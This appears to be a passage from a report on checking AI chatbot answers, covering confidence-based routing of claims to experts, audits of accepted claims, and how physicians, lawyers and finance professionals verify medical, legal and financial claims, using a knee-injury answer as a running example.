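How many pairs the method accepts depends on how well it measures confidence. Jung and colleagues gave the model a few example judgements from each of several human raters, had it predict how each would judge a pair, and averaged the probabilities. Low confidence then meant that the simulated raters disagreed. Pairs below the threshold went from a cheap model to a stronger one, and the method gave no judgement if the strongest model was still not confident enough. An expert could then judge those pairs.

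The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some models and tested on answers from others, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. A change of subject, such as from general chat to drug interactions, could be a harder test. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, not whether the claims are true. If those people were generalists who all missed the same error, a checker that made the same mistake would count as correct.

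Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to factual answers. Their checker first judges an answer from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains and flags the answer for human review. Calibration sets the two thresholds together to keep the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong below a chosen limit. This guarantee strictly applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and trying many pairs weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version.

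With a limit of 20% wrong verdicts, one checker settled 7% of the answers to a set of open-domain questions from its own knowledge and 82% when it could search the web. Three months later, the search results had changed considerably, but the error rates stayed below their limits.

The results are less encouraging for high-stakes claims. With a limit of 5%, no checker settled more than 21% of the answers on any of the four question sets. All four checkers were small models, so stronger ones might do better. The questions were mostly general knowledge. In the main results, the labels treated as correct came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference. Badshah and colleagues did not carry out the human review.

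Even a 5% limit is far too loose for a claim that could do serious harm. If L is $10,000, a $15 expert check is worthwhile under the cost rule unless p is below 0.17%. To show with 95% confidence that a checker's error rate is that low, a project would need about 1,800 accepted calibration claims with no mistakes. Collecting expert labels for that many claims could be a large project in itself.

In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds to divide items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. They report a 79% lower labelling cost on common benchmarks. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that narrows several answers to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer. The method picks an answer automatically only if it can certify the choice. An expert given the shortlist would have fewer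 answers to read.

### Learning which claims to send

A threshold uses only the checker's confidence, while learned routing trains a second model on past labels to predict where the checker will be wrong, possibly from several signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses such a model to choose which content moderation cases go to human reviewers, based on the predicted chance of an error and practical limits such as the reviewers' capacity. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) uses a similar method for product data in online shopping, and separates cases where more reasoning by a model is likely to help from those that need a person.

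The same idea can divide the work of labelling preferences between people and machines. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels which of two answers is better. The researchers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, on these labels, then have people annotate selected pairs and train it again. The difference between two scores gives the probability that people would prefer the first answer:

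P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores differ by 2, the probability is 88%. If the machine's label contradicts such a strong prediction, the pair would be an obvious candidate for a human check. But if the label and the prediction are wrong in the same way, there is no conflict to notice.

Lail's method deals more directly with how to use experts' time. The checker predicts how a group of experts would divide over a label. A regression on labels already collected then estimates how many real labels that prediction is equivalent to. The method combines the prediction, weighted by that number, with any real labels for the item, and ranks items by how much one more label should reduce the remaining ignorance.

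For example, suppose the checker predicts that experts will divide evenly over each of two claims, and each prediction counts as much as five labels. The first claim has no real labels, while the second has ten, five on each side. Both claims look equally uncertain, but the standard deviation of the estimated division is 20 percentage points for the first and 12.5 for the second. The next label should go to the first claim, because there is already fair evidence that people disagree about the second.

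Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other. With labels for a tenth of the pairs, the method removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed nearly as much error (14.3 units against 15.0). A small project could reasonably start with that rule, although it doesn't help when every claim has the same number of labels. The labels also came from crowdworkers, not from experts who disagreed about medicine or law.

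Learned routing has a further problem if experts label only the claims the router sends them. The project then has no expert labels to show errors in the other claims, and the router may keep withholding claims with the same errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* treats human review as the truth, although it notes in its limitations section that people can be inconsistent. If the reviewers are generalists, the router may learn to find only the errors that generalists notice.

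### Routing the knee answer

The figures below, including the fees, are invented. They assume that the expert catches 90% of errors in the claims an expert could settle. After a quick search, a generalist has accepted the claims about the drugs, the deadline and the withdrawal.

| Claim | p | L | Expected saving | Fee | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril | 10% | $5,000 | $450 | $15 | Physician or pharmacist |
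| Two years to file for workers' compensation | 30% | $10,000 | $2,700 | $50 | Employment lawyer |
| No penalty on withdrawals for medical bills | 20% | $1,000 | $180 | $25 | Tax specialist |
| The manufacturer is privately reviewing the product | unknown | unknown | about $0 | any | No expert; leave unsettled or ask the manufacturer |
| The person should rest more | 5% | $100 | $4.50 | $15 | No escalation |

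The manufacturer's review shows why the rule includes d. No outside expert can see the company's private files, so d is close to zero, and paying an expert would not be worthwhile even if the claim were very harmful.

Since the location is missing, the project should ask the lawyer whether it is safe to state a filing deadline without knowing where the person works. Otherwise the expensive check may only produce another "not enough information".

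A generalist who sees that deadlines vary by place may well report doubt about the two-year deadline, and that doubt would send the claim to the lawyer. The generalist may feel sure about the ibuprofen claim because the drug is familiar, a second generalist may agree, and an automated checker may also give high confidence. If so, only a trigger based on subject or severity would send the claim to the physician.

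### Estimating the errors that nobody doubts

Triggers based on uncertainty miss confident errors because they depend on signs of doubt. Making these triggers more sensitive mostly sends the expert more claims that people were slightly unsure about, and still misses the claims they were sure about. Triggers based on subject or severity can catch a confident error, but only if someone has recognised that the claim belongs to a dangerous category.

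A project can estimate how many such errors remain by having experts audit a random sample of the claims it accepted without escalation. The experts shouldn't know that a generalist accepted the claims, because knowing this could make them more likely to agree.

Suppose 600 claims remain, and an expert checks 100 of them for $1,500 and marks 4 as false. The simplest estimate is that 24 of the 600 are false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 60. If the expert had found no false claims among the 100, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, the expert would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors.

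The expert's own mistakes can change the estimate considerably. If a is the share of sampled claims the expert marks as false, the corrected error rate is

e = (a − g) / (d − g)

where d is the expert's detection rate and g is the expert's false alarm rate. With d at 90% and no false alarms, the 4% in the sample becomes 4.4%, or about 27 of the 600 claims. With a false alarm rate of just 2%, it falls to 2.3%, or about 14 claims. When real errors are rare, it is therefore worth having a second expert look at every claim the first one rejects. That won't reveal errors that both experts would miss.

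A project can audit high-stakes claims more heavily, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group. If 100 of the 600 claims are high-stakes, the expert might check 50 of those and 50 of the other 500. If the expert found 5 errors in the high-stakes sample and 1 in the other, that would suggest 10 errors in each group, an overall rate of 3.3%. Without weighting, 6 errors in 100 checks would give a rate of 6%.

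The audit also provides the value of p for the cost rule. In this example, p is about 10% for high-stakes claims and 2% for the others, before any correction for the expert's mistakes. With a $15 fee and a detection rate of 90%, escalation would be worth the fee when an error would cause more than $167 of harm in the first group or $833 in the second. The audited claims can also be used to train a router or calibrate a threshold. Because they include claims that nobody doubted, they contain errors that the other triggers would have missed.

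## How clinicians check medical claims

A physician or pharmacist who receives the ibuprofen claim from the knee answer should also see the user's question, the full answer, the country and the date, since any of these could change the verdict. Without the question, the reviewer wouldn't know why the person takes lisinopril, which doctors prescribe for both high blood pressure and heart failure.

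### Checking the ibuprofen claim against drug labels

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). The US prescribing information in RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026) has a section on combining the two types of drug. It warns that the combination can damage the kidneys, and possibly cause acute kidney failure, in patients who:

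- are elderly
- are volume-depleted (short of body fluid), which includes people on diuretics
- already have poor kidney function

The damage is usually reversible. The label also warns that NSAIDs may weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure, and it tells clinicians to monitor the kidney function of anyone who takes both.

The *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, tells people who buy ibuprofen without a prescription to ask a doctor first if they have high blood pressure, heart disease or kidney disease, take a diuretic, or are 60 or older. People who take any other drug should ask a doctor or pharmacist. The person with the injured knee has high blood pressure and takes another drug, so they have two reasons to ask.

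How risky the combination is depends on facts that the knee question leaves out:

| Person taking lisinopril for high blood pressure | In a risk group for kidney damage? | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, healthy kidneys, no diuretic | No | The labels don't rule out ibuprofen, but the person should ask first |
| Aged 50, takes a diuretic | Yes | Calling the combination safe is wrong and could cause harm |
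| Aged 45, has kidney disease | Yes | The same, and the person has another reason to ask a doctor |

Even for the 35-year-old, the labels don't establish that the combination is safe, because they list groups at higher risk without ruling out harm to others.

The claim in the knee answer has no conditions, so it means that all three people can take ibuprofen safely. A reviewer should mark it as refuted. A better version, which the two labels support, would be "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of some people who take lisinopril and may make lisinopril work less well, so ask a doctor or pharmacist first."

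A generalist could have found both labels, but the lisinopril label's passage on the interaction refers only to NSAIDs, so someone who searched the section for "ibuprofen" would miss the warning. A clinician knows which class each drug belongs to and which facts about the patient to ask for.

### Matching the reviewer and the evidence to the claim

A drug label is good evidence about a drug's known risks, but it doesn't compare the painkillers someone with a knee injury could take. To check a claim that one painkiller is a better choice than another, the reviewer would need a treatment guideline. Both labels above are American, so a reviewer in another country should check the local equivalents.

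*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases built around local medical practice. Physicians in China wrote criteria for a good answer to each case, drawing on guidelines and that practice. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the remaining cases against Chinese and international guidelines.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divides the work further. Seven specialists wrote the criteria and linked each medical claim to at least one source. Three other clinicians checked the evidence and whether it applied to the case, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. Checking whether the evidence applies is useful because a genuine source may not fit the patient. For example, the kidney warning for elderly patients doesn't show that a healthy 35-year-old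 faces the same risk.

Medicine is also too broad for any one physician to be an expert on every claim. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, matched 149 practising US physicians to questions from their own specialties. Other physicians had asked most of the questions on OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. The reviewers saw two answers without knowing which system had written each, and said which was better on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of verification and completeness. They took a median of 127 seconds per comparison.

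Physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of verification. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, which seems generous. No physicians from other specialties judged the same pairs, so the study doesn't establish how much matching by specialty helped.

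Physicians in the study preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models on accuracy, but the company supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the reviewers had accounts with it. The preference was weaker among those without accounts. Every system also won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may have contained more correct detail, or physicians may have taken length as a sign of quality. Choosing the more accurate of two answers doesn't show that either is free of errors, and two minutes leaves little time to look up the claims in both.

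### Judging accuracy, harm and omission separately

An answer with no false claims may still be dangerous if it leaves something out, while some false claims may do no harm. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, reports that chatbots gave unsafe advice, such as that infants should drink water, and omitted emergency precautions related to miscarriage. It also describes a chatbot that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

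For the knee answer, a reviewer could record three separate judgements:

- Accuracy: refuted, because the claim of safety has no conditions.
- Possible harm: serious for someone in a risk group, though usually reversible.
- Omission: the answer doesn't ask about age, kidney disease, dehydration or diuretics.

Studies that judge accuracy and harm separately can reach different conclusions about the same answers. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested recent chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice. That is encouraging, although answers about a wrist injury are probably less likely to cause serious harm than answers about drug interactions.

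Clear definitions may also help reviewers agree. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers scored 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes. They rated safety, accuracy and consistency with guidelines separately, using criteria set in advance and a list of six guideline elements to look for on each question. Agreement between reviewers was 0.87 to 0.88 on all three measures, where 1 is perfect. Feng and colleagues' physicians agreed much less, but they had a wider range of questions and gave preferences instead of applying fixed criteria.

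Some scales combine problems that should be scored separately. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* gives a score of 0 to an answer that is inaccurate or lacks key information, so the score alone doesn't distinguish an error from an omission. The study classed 17% of the experts' answers as incorrect, and 10% of them as potentially harmful or misleading, so an expert's answer is not automatically a safe reference for judging a chatbot.

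An audit that Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026 also used a single scale. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects in February 2025: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the 250 answers as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic.

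HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that the experts considered 124 answers (49.6%) problematic, 75 of them somewhat problematic and 49 highly problematic. Counting only the highly problematic answers lowers the share to about a fifth.

The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsuitable advice. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often chatbots give bad answers to ordinary questions. Headlines such as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* make the finding sound more general than it is. The companies have released several newer models since February 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

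### How HealthBench turned physicians' judgements into criteria

An expert's verdict on one answer is hard to reuse when a new model answers the same question differently. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses criteria that physicians wrote for judging any answer to a given conversation. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the benchmark covers 26 specialties and 49 languages.

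HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between an AI system and a patient or clinician. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to expose weaknesses in a model. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so scores on it don't show how often a model makes errors in everyday use.

The 48,562 different criteria, roughly ten per conversation, cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. For the knee question, physicians might award 7 points to an answer that asks about kidney disease and deduct 9 from one that calls ibuprofen safe without conditions. An answer that did both would lose only 2 points overall. A project that uses such a score should report dangerous claims separately, because points for good advice can offset the deduction for them.

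OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model applies the criteria, and OpenAI checked its grading by having physicians apply some of the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether an answer met one criterion. In most cases, two physicians judged the same answer by the same criterion.

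The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians who gave that verdict at random would still agree about 65% of the time. Treating every case as if it had two physicians, kappa is roughly

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

OpenAI measured agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. This is lower than 77.5%, probably because OpenAI's measure gives "not met", the less common verdict, as much weight as "met".

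This test covers only 34 criteria that OpenAI used across many conversations. It gives much less information about the thousands that were each written for a single conversation, such as a criterion that names a drug and dose. Physicians might agree more on those because they are specific, or less because few other people have tested the wording.

### Benchmarks since HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask in their work, whereas the original HealthBench covered general health conversations. It has 525 cases, each with its own criteria from physicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *Provider Education* (2026), a set of slides for clinicians, says that 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed and that the cases came from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians reviewed each case over three phases. More reviewers should catch more badly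 written criteria. But OpenAI also made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates, so the new benchmark, like the original, is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often they fail in practice.

HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for answer length, because length can influence an automated grader. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a project should look for the same problem when physicians grade answers.

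ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade them. On average, the answers met 10 of the 30 criteria. An answer could miss criteria without being wrong, because a brief, correct reply can leave out many items on a long list. The choice of cases may also have lowered the scores, since the researchers had kept only those on which AI models scored 50% or less.

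All 30 criteria carry equal weight, so an omission such as failing to warn about a dangerous dose lowers the score only as much as failing a minor criterion about communication. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't reflect how serious different errors are. The benchmark with linked evidence weights its criteria by clinical importance and possible harm, which seems better for high-stakes claims, although physicians may disagree about the weights too.

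### Checking text against a patient's record

Some medical AI systems write notes about a particular patient instead of answering general questions. The reviewer has to compare each statement in the note with the patient's record or a transcript of the visit. For example, the reviewer might be able to confirm that the patient has healthy kidneys from a recent blood test, but not from a medical textbook.

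*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) covers 823 clinical encounters and uses criteria that clinicians wrote for each case. Case-specific criteria make sense because a detail that is trivial in one patient's note, such as occasional ibuprofen use, may be essential in another's. Canvas Medical developed Hyperscribe, the platform the encounters come from, and paid for the clinicians' work. Five of the clinicians who evaluated the criteria helped write the paper.

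A program can do part of this checking. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, tests AI agents on 100 tasks involving electronic health records. It automatically checks what the agent changed in the record and uses criteria to judge the agent's reasoning and documentation. A program can confirm that an agent ordered a kidney test, but deciding whether the patient needed one takes clinical judgement.

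A record can also supply what the knee question lacks, such as the person's age, kidney function and other prescriptions. But it may be out of date or omit drugs that the person buys without a prescription, so a note can match the record and still be wrong about the patient.

### Why physicians disagree

When two physicians give different verdicts, one may have made a mistake. They may also work in places with different practices, or the medical evidence may be unsettled. The question may also leave out information that each physician has filled in differently.

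The data from HealthBench gives most support to the fourth explanation. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare how often graders disagreed:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Unsettled medicine only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

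Surprisingly, whether the medicine was unsettled made almost no difference to how much physicians disagreed, perhaps because they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not which treatment was best. Two physicians who would prescribe different drugs can still agree that an answer mentioned the uncertainty in the evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians agree about unsettled medicine. The categories also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so much of the disagreement would probably remain even if every question included more context.

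Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would help even less. Differences in overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so this is weak evidence against assigning cases by specialty.

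The amount of plain error is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice. If every criterion had one correct verdict and all the disagreement came from independent mistakes by equally accurate physicians, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is roughly the 22.5% disagreement rate. Both physicians in a pair would be wrong in less than 2% of cases, or more often if physicians tend to make the same mistakes.

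Experts can be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. Grading a chatbot's answers is a different task, but it would be useful to have each physician grade some answers twice. If physicians often changed their own verdicts, a disagreement between two of them would be weaker evidence of a real difference of opinion.

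Local practice is harder to assess. HealthBench's physicians had worked in 60 countries, but the analysis didn't compare verdicts by country. A project could make that comparison by asking reviewers which country's guidance they used. If reviewers in one country support a claim and those in another reject it, the project should record both verdicts by country instead of averaging them.

### When to record "experts disagree"

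Voting is a reasonable way to deal with careless mistakes, but it works badly when physicians interpret the claim differently. One might accept the ibuprofen claim while imagining a healthy 35-year-old, and two others might reject it while imagining a 72-year-old. The majority would give the right label here, but different reviewers could easily vote the other way. It would be better to add the missing conditions to the claim and ask again.

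A panel should therefore go through a few steps before it decides that experts disagree:

1. Check that everyone judged the same claim, with the same facts about the patient, for the same country and date.
2. Ask each physician for a reason and the passage that supports it.
3. Let the physicians read each other's evidence and correct any mistakes. If one of them has found a warning that the others missed, the warning should decide the matter even if two people voted the other way.
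4. Bring in someone from the relevant specialty if the dispute turns on knowledge that the panel lacks.
5. Record "experts disagree" if qualified physicians still reach different conclusions and each side has credible evidence.

When physicians disagree about a claim, the record should include how many took each side and why. Further searching may not settle the claim, because the physicians may have read the same trials and interpreted them differently.

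A small panel can't measure how divided a profession is. If physicians in general are split evenly on a question, a panel of three will be unanimous 25% of the time. If they are split 90 to 10, the panel will divide two to one 27% of the time. On a panel of nine, at least eight physicians would agree only 4% of the time with an even split, but 77% of the time with a 90 to 10 split. Asking nine physicians about every claim would be wasteful, so a project could start with two or three and add more only where their reasons suggest a real dispute.

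The new label also affects how to score an answer. If physicians disagree about whether a treatment works, a chatbot that presents either view as settled is overconfident, even if most of the panel holds that view. A statement that experts disagree would be supported. The project may still have to decide what to tell users while the disagreement lasts. If one side warns of serious harm, the project can include the warning without implying that the panel was unanimous.

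## How lawyers and finance professionals check claims

The lawyer checking the filing deadline in the knee answer and the tax specialist checking the withdrawal claim both work mostly from documents, such as statutes, court decisions, company filings and official rules. They look things up, which a generalist can often do too, and they decide what a document means and whether it applies to the person who asked.

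### Five questions about a legal claim

A legal claim normally needs an authority behind it, such as a statute, a court rule or an earlier decision. A checker can test that authority by asking five questions in order:

| Question | What the checker does | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited authority exist? | Look up the name and the reference together | Generalist |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text for the exact words | Generalist |
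| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage in context and work out what the court decided | Lawyer |
| Is it still good law? | Look for later decisions or amendments that overturned it | Lawyer |
| Does it apply in this place, on this date? | Compare the person's situation with the rule's conditions | Lawyer |

A "no" to any question rules out that citation, but it doesn't prove the claim false. A chatbot can attach an invented case to a correct statement of law, so the checker still has to look for a real authority.

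Checking a legal citation requires confirming that the reference and the case name match. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of 995 F.2d 348 cited next to the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The reference is genuine, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A generalist who looked up only the number would find a real case and might not notice that the name was wrong.

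Quotations are easier to check because a text search is enough. Liu and colleagues made false quotations for their tests by swapping one or two words for synonyms, such as "exclusions" for "carve-outs". Someone reading for meaning might miss the change, but a search for the exact words would find no match.

The main obstacle for a generalist is access to court decisions. In Liu and colleagues' test set, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in the study, flagged 66% of them as invented. A checker should record such a citation as "not found" instead. For many cases, only the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers. Checking is easier for generalists in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court judgments since 2001.

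Checking whether a decision supports a claim is harder, because judges recount both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts before they reach the holding, the point of law they decide. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Westlaw AI tool's answer that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. Those words appear in the decision, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. A generalist who searched for the phrase would find it and accept the citation.

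In another example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI explained a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as if it still held, and supported it by citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned that rule. CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Westlaw puts a red flag on such cases, but the flag means only that at least one point in the case no longer holds, so a lawyer has to find out which.

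An answer can cite a real, current and relevant rule and still be wrong for the person asking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The general rule allows 30 days, but the next paragraph allows 60 when a federal agency is a party, so an answer of 30 days would be wrong.

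Taranukhin and Shwartz propose separate labels for when an authority supports only part of a claim, doesn't address it, or doesn't apply because of the place or date, and for when authorities conflict. The Japanese benchmark would group many of these cases under "not enough information". They tried the labels on only 18 short answers, which they had written themselves. The test shows that people can use the labels, but not how common each problem is.

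### The filing deadline in the knee answer

The claim that the person has two years to file for workers' compensation comes without an authority, so the lawyer has to find one, and that is impossible without knowing the state. Three invented states show why:

| State | Rule | Verdict on "within two years" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two years from the injury | Supported |
| B | One year from the injury | Refuted |
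| C | Two years from the injury, if the worker tells the employer within 30 days | Supported, but with a serious omission |

Even a lawyer has to leave the label at "not enough information" until someone supplies the state. If the chatbot had claimed that workers in every state have two years, a single state with a shorter limit would refute it.

The lawyer can still judge whether it was safe to give a deadline at all. Taranukhin and Shwartz would score how an answer handles missing information separately from its accuracy, and a high-risk answer that presented an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for how it handled missing information. A better answer to the knee question would ask where the person works, explain that deadlines vary, and warn against waiting. Refusing to answer would be safer than guessing, but it would withhold general information the person could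 use.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that models are likely to make false statements when they answer despite having few facts, and that lay people's vague or mistaken legal terms may make this worse. A project could have generalists flag every legal deadline that doesn't name the place where it applies. This would take no legal knowledge, and it would catch the knee claim even if the rater didn't doubt it.

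### How often legal research tools were wrong

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested whether AI tools made for lawyers avoid such errors. Their study, published in final form in 2025, covered Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The companies had claimed that this method avoided all or nearly all hallucinations.

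The researchers registered their questions before running the tests, so they couldn't select the ones that the tools got wrong. There were 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed
- 22 with a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion

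They scored every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then, if it was, for whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its main points.

A correct legal statement still needs a citation that supports it, because a lawyer who cites the wrong case misleads the court about the authority for that statement.

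To test the scoring, a fourth person relabelled 48 answers using only the written instructions. The labels matched on 41 (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for such complex answers, but it covers only the three broad outcomes, so two people who agreed that an answer was a hallucination could still disagree about which sentence was false.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
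|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the last column is about as low as Lexis+ AI's, mainly because most of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

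Westlaw's answers were also longer, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were independent and equally likely in every stretch of text, shortening Westlaw's answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would reduce its hallucination rate to

1 − (1 − 0.33)^(219/350) ≈ 22%

Length could therefore explain much of the difference between the two tools, but probably not all of it.

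The tools did best on the questions with a false premise, but this is weak evidence that they can handle lay people's misunderstandings. Some of the premises were absurd, and an answer counted as correct even if it only reported finding no relevant source. A plausible mistake, such as a worker getting a deadline wrong, would be a harder test.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the tools failed in ordinary use. The tests also date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

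### Legal evidence from 2026

More recent studies don't settle how accurate current tools are. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates count only errors that a generalist could find by looking up the case. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so there was more to check.

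*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count isn't an error rate, and its growth may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by courts. A dispute before a federal court in October 2026 involved someone who admitted copying legal points from a Westlaw AI tool into court filings without checking them. Texas has proposed that people who sign court filings vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. That proposal roughly covers the first three questions in the table above, but not whether a case is still good law or applies to the facts.

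*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. In one, law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to those written by other professors. According to the review, this is a poor test of reliability. A professor could reasonably prefer a clear and thorough answer without checking every case in it.

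### Checking a financial claim

Financial claims often contain a number, so the checker has some arithmetic to do as well as some reading. The steps are:

1. Identify the company or person and the period.
2. Find the filing or official rule for that period.
3. Recompute the figure from its parts.
4. Check the units and the date.
5. Separate the factual claim from advice that depends on the person's circumstances.

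Boeing's cost of goods sold in its 2022 financial year was $63,078 million. A chatbot that gave the figure as $63,078 would be wrong by a factor of a million, even though every digit was right. Similarly, a profit margin that rises from 10% to 12% has risen by two percentage points, or by 20%, so "a 2% increase" is wrong or at least misleading.

Some steps in checking a financial claim require professional training even when the arithmetic is simple. For example, a company may report both adjusted and unadjusted operating income, and a generalist could use the wrong one. One solution is for a professional to choose the figures and record the method, so that a generalist could repeat the arithmetic without deciding which figures to use. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), finance experts wrote 537 questions and recorded the source documents and a step-by-step solution for each. A different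 expert then checked the calculations.

### The retirement-account claim

To check a claim about retirement contribution limits, a checker needs to know the year and the person's age. The IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025) gives the most that someone can pay into a 401(k), a retirement account offered through an employer. The limit was $23,500 for 2025, so a chatbot that still gives that figure is a year out of date. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the 2026 total is $32,500 for most people aged 50 or over, and those aged 60 to 63 can add $11,250 to the basic limit, for a total of $35,750.

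A page that looks official can also be a poor source. ustax.tools' *401(k) and IRA Contribution Limits for 2027* cites an IRS notice dated 12 November 2026. Anyone who used that page in October 2026 would be relying on a notice dated the following month, so they should label a claim about the 2027 limit "not enough information".

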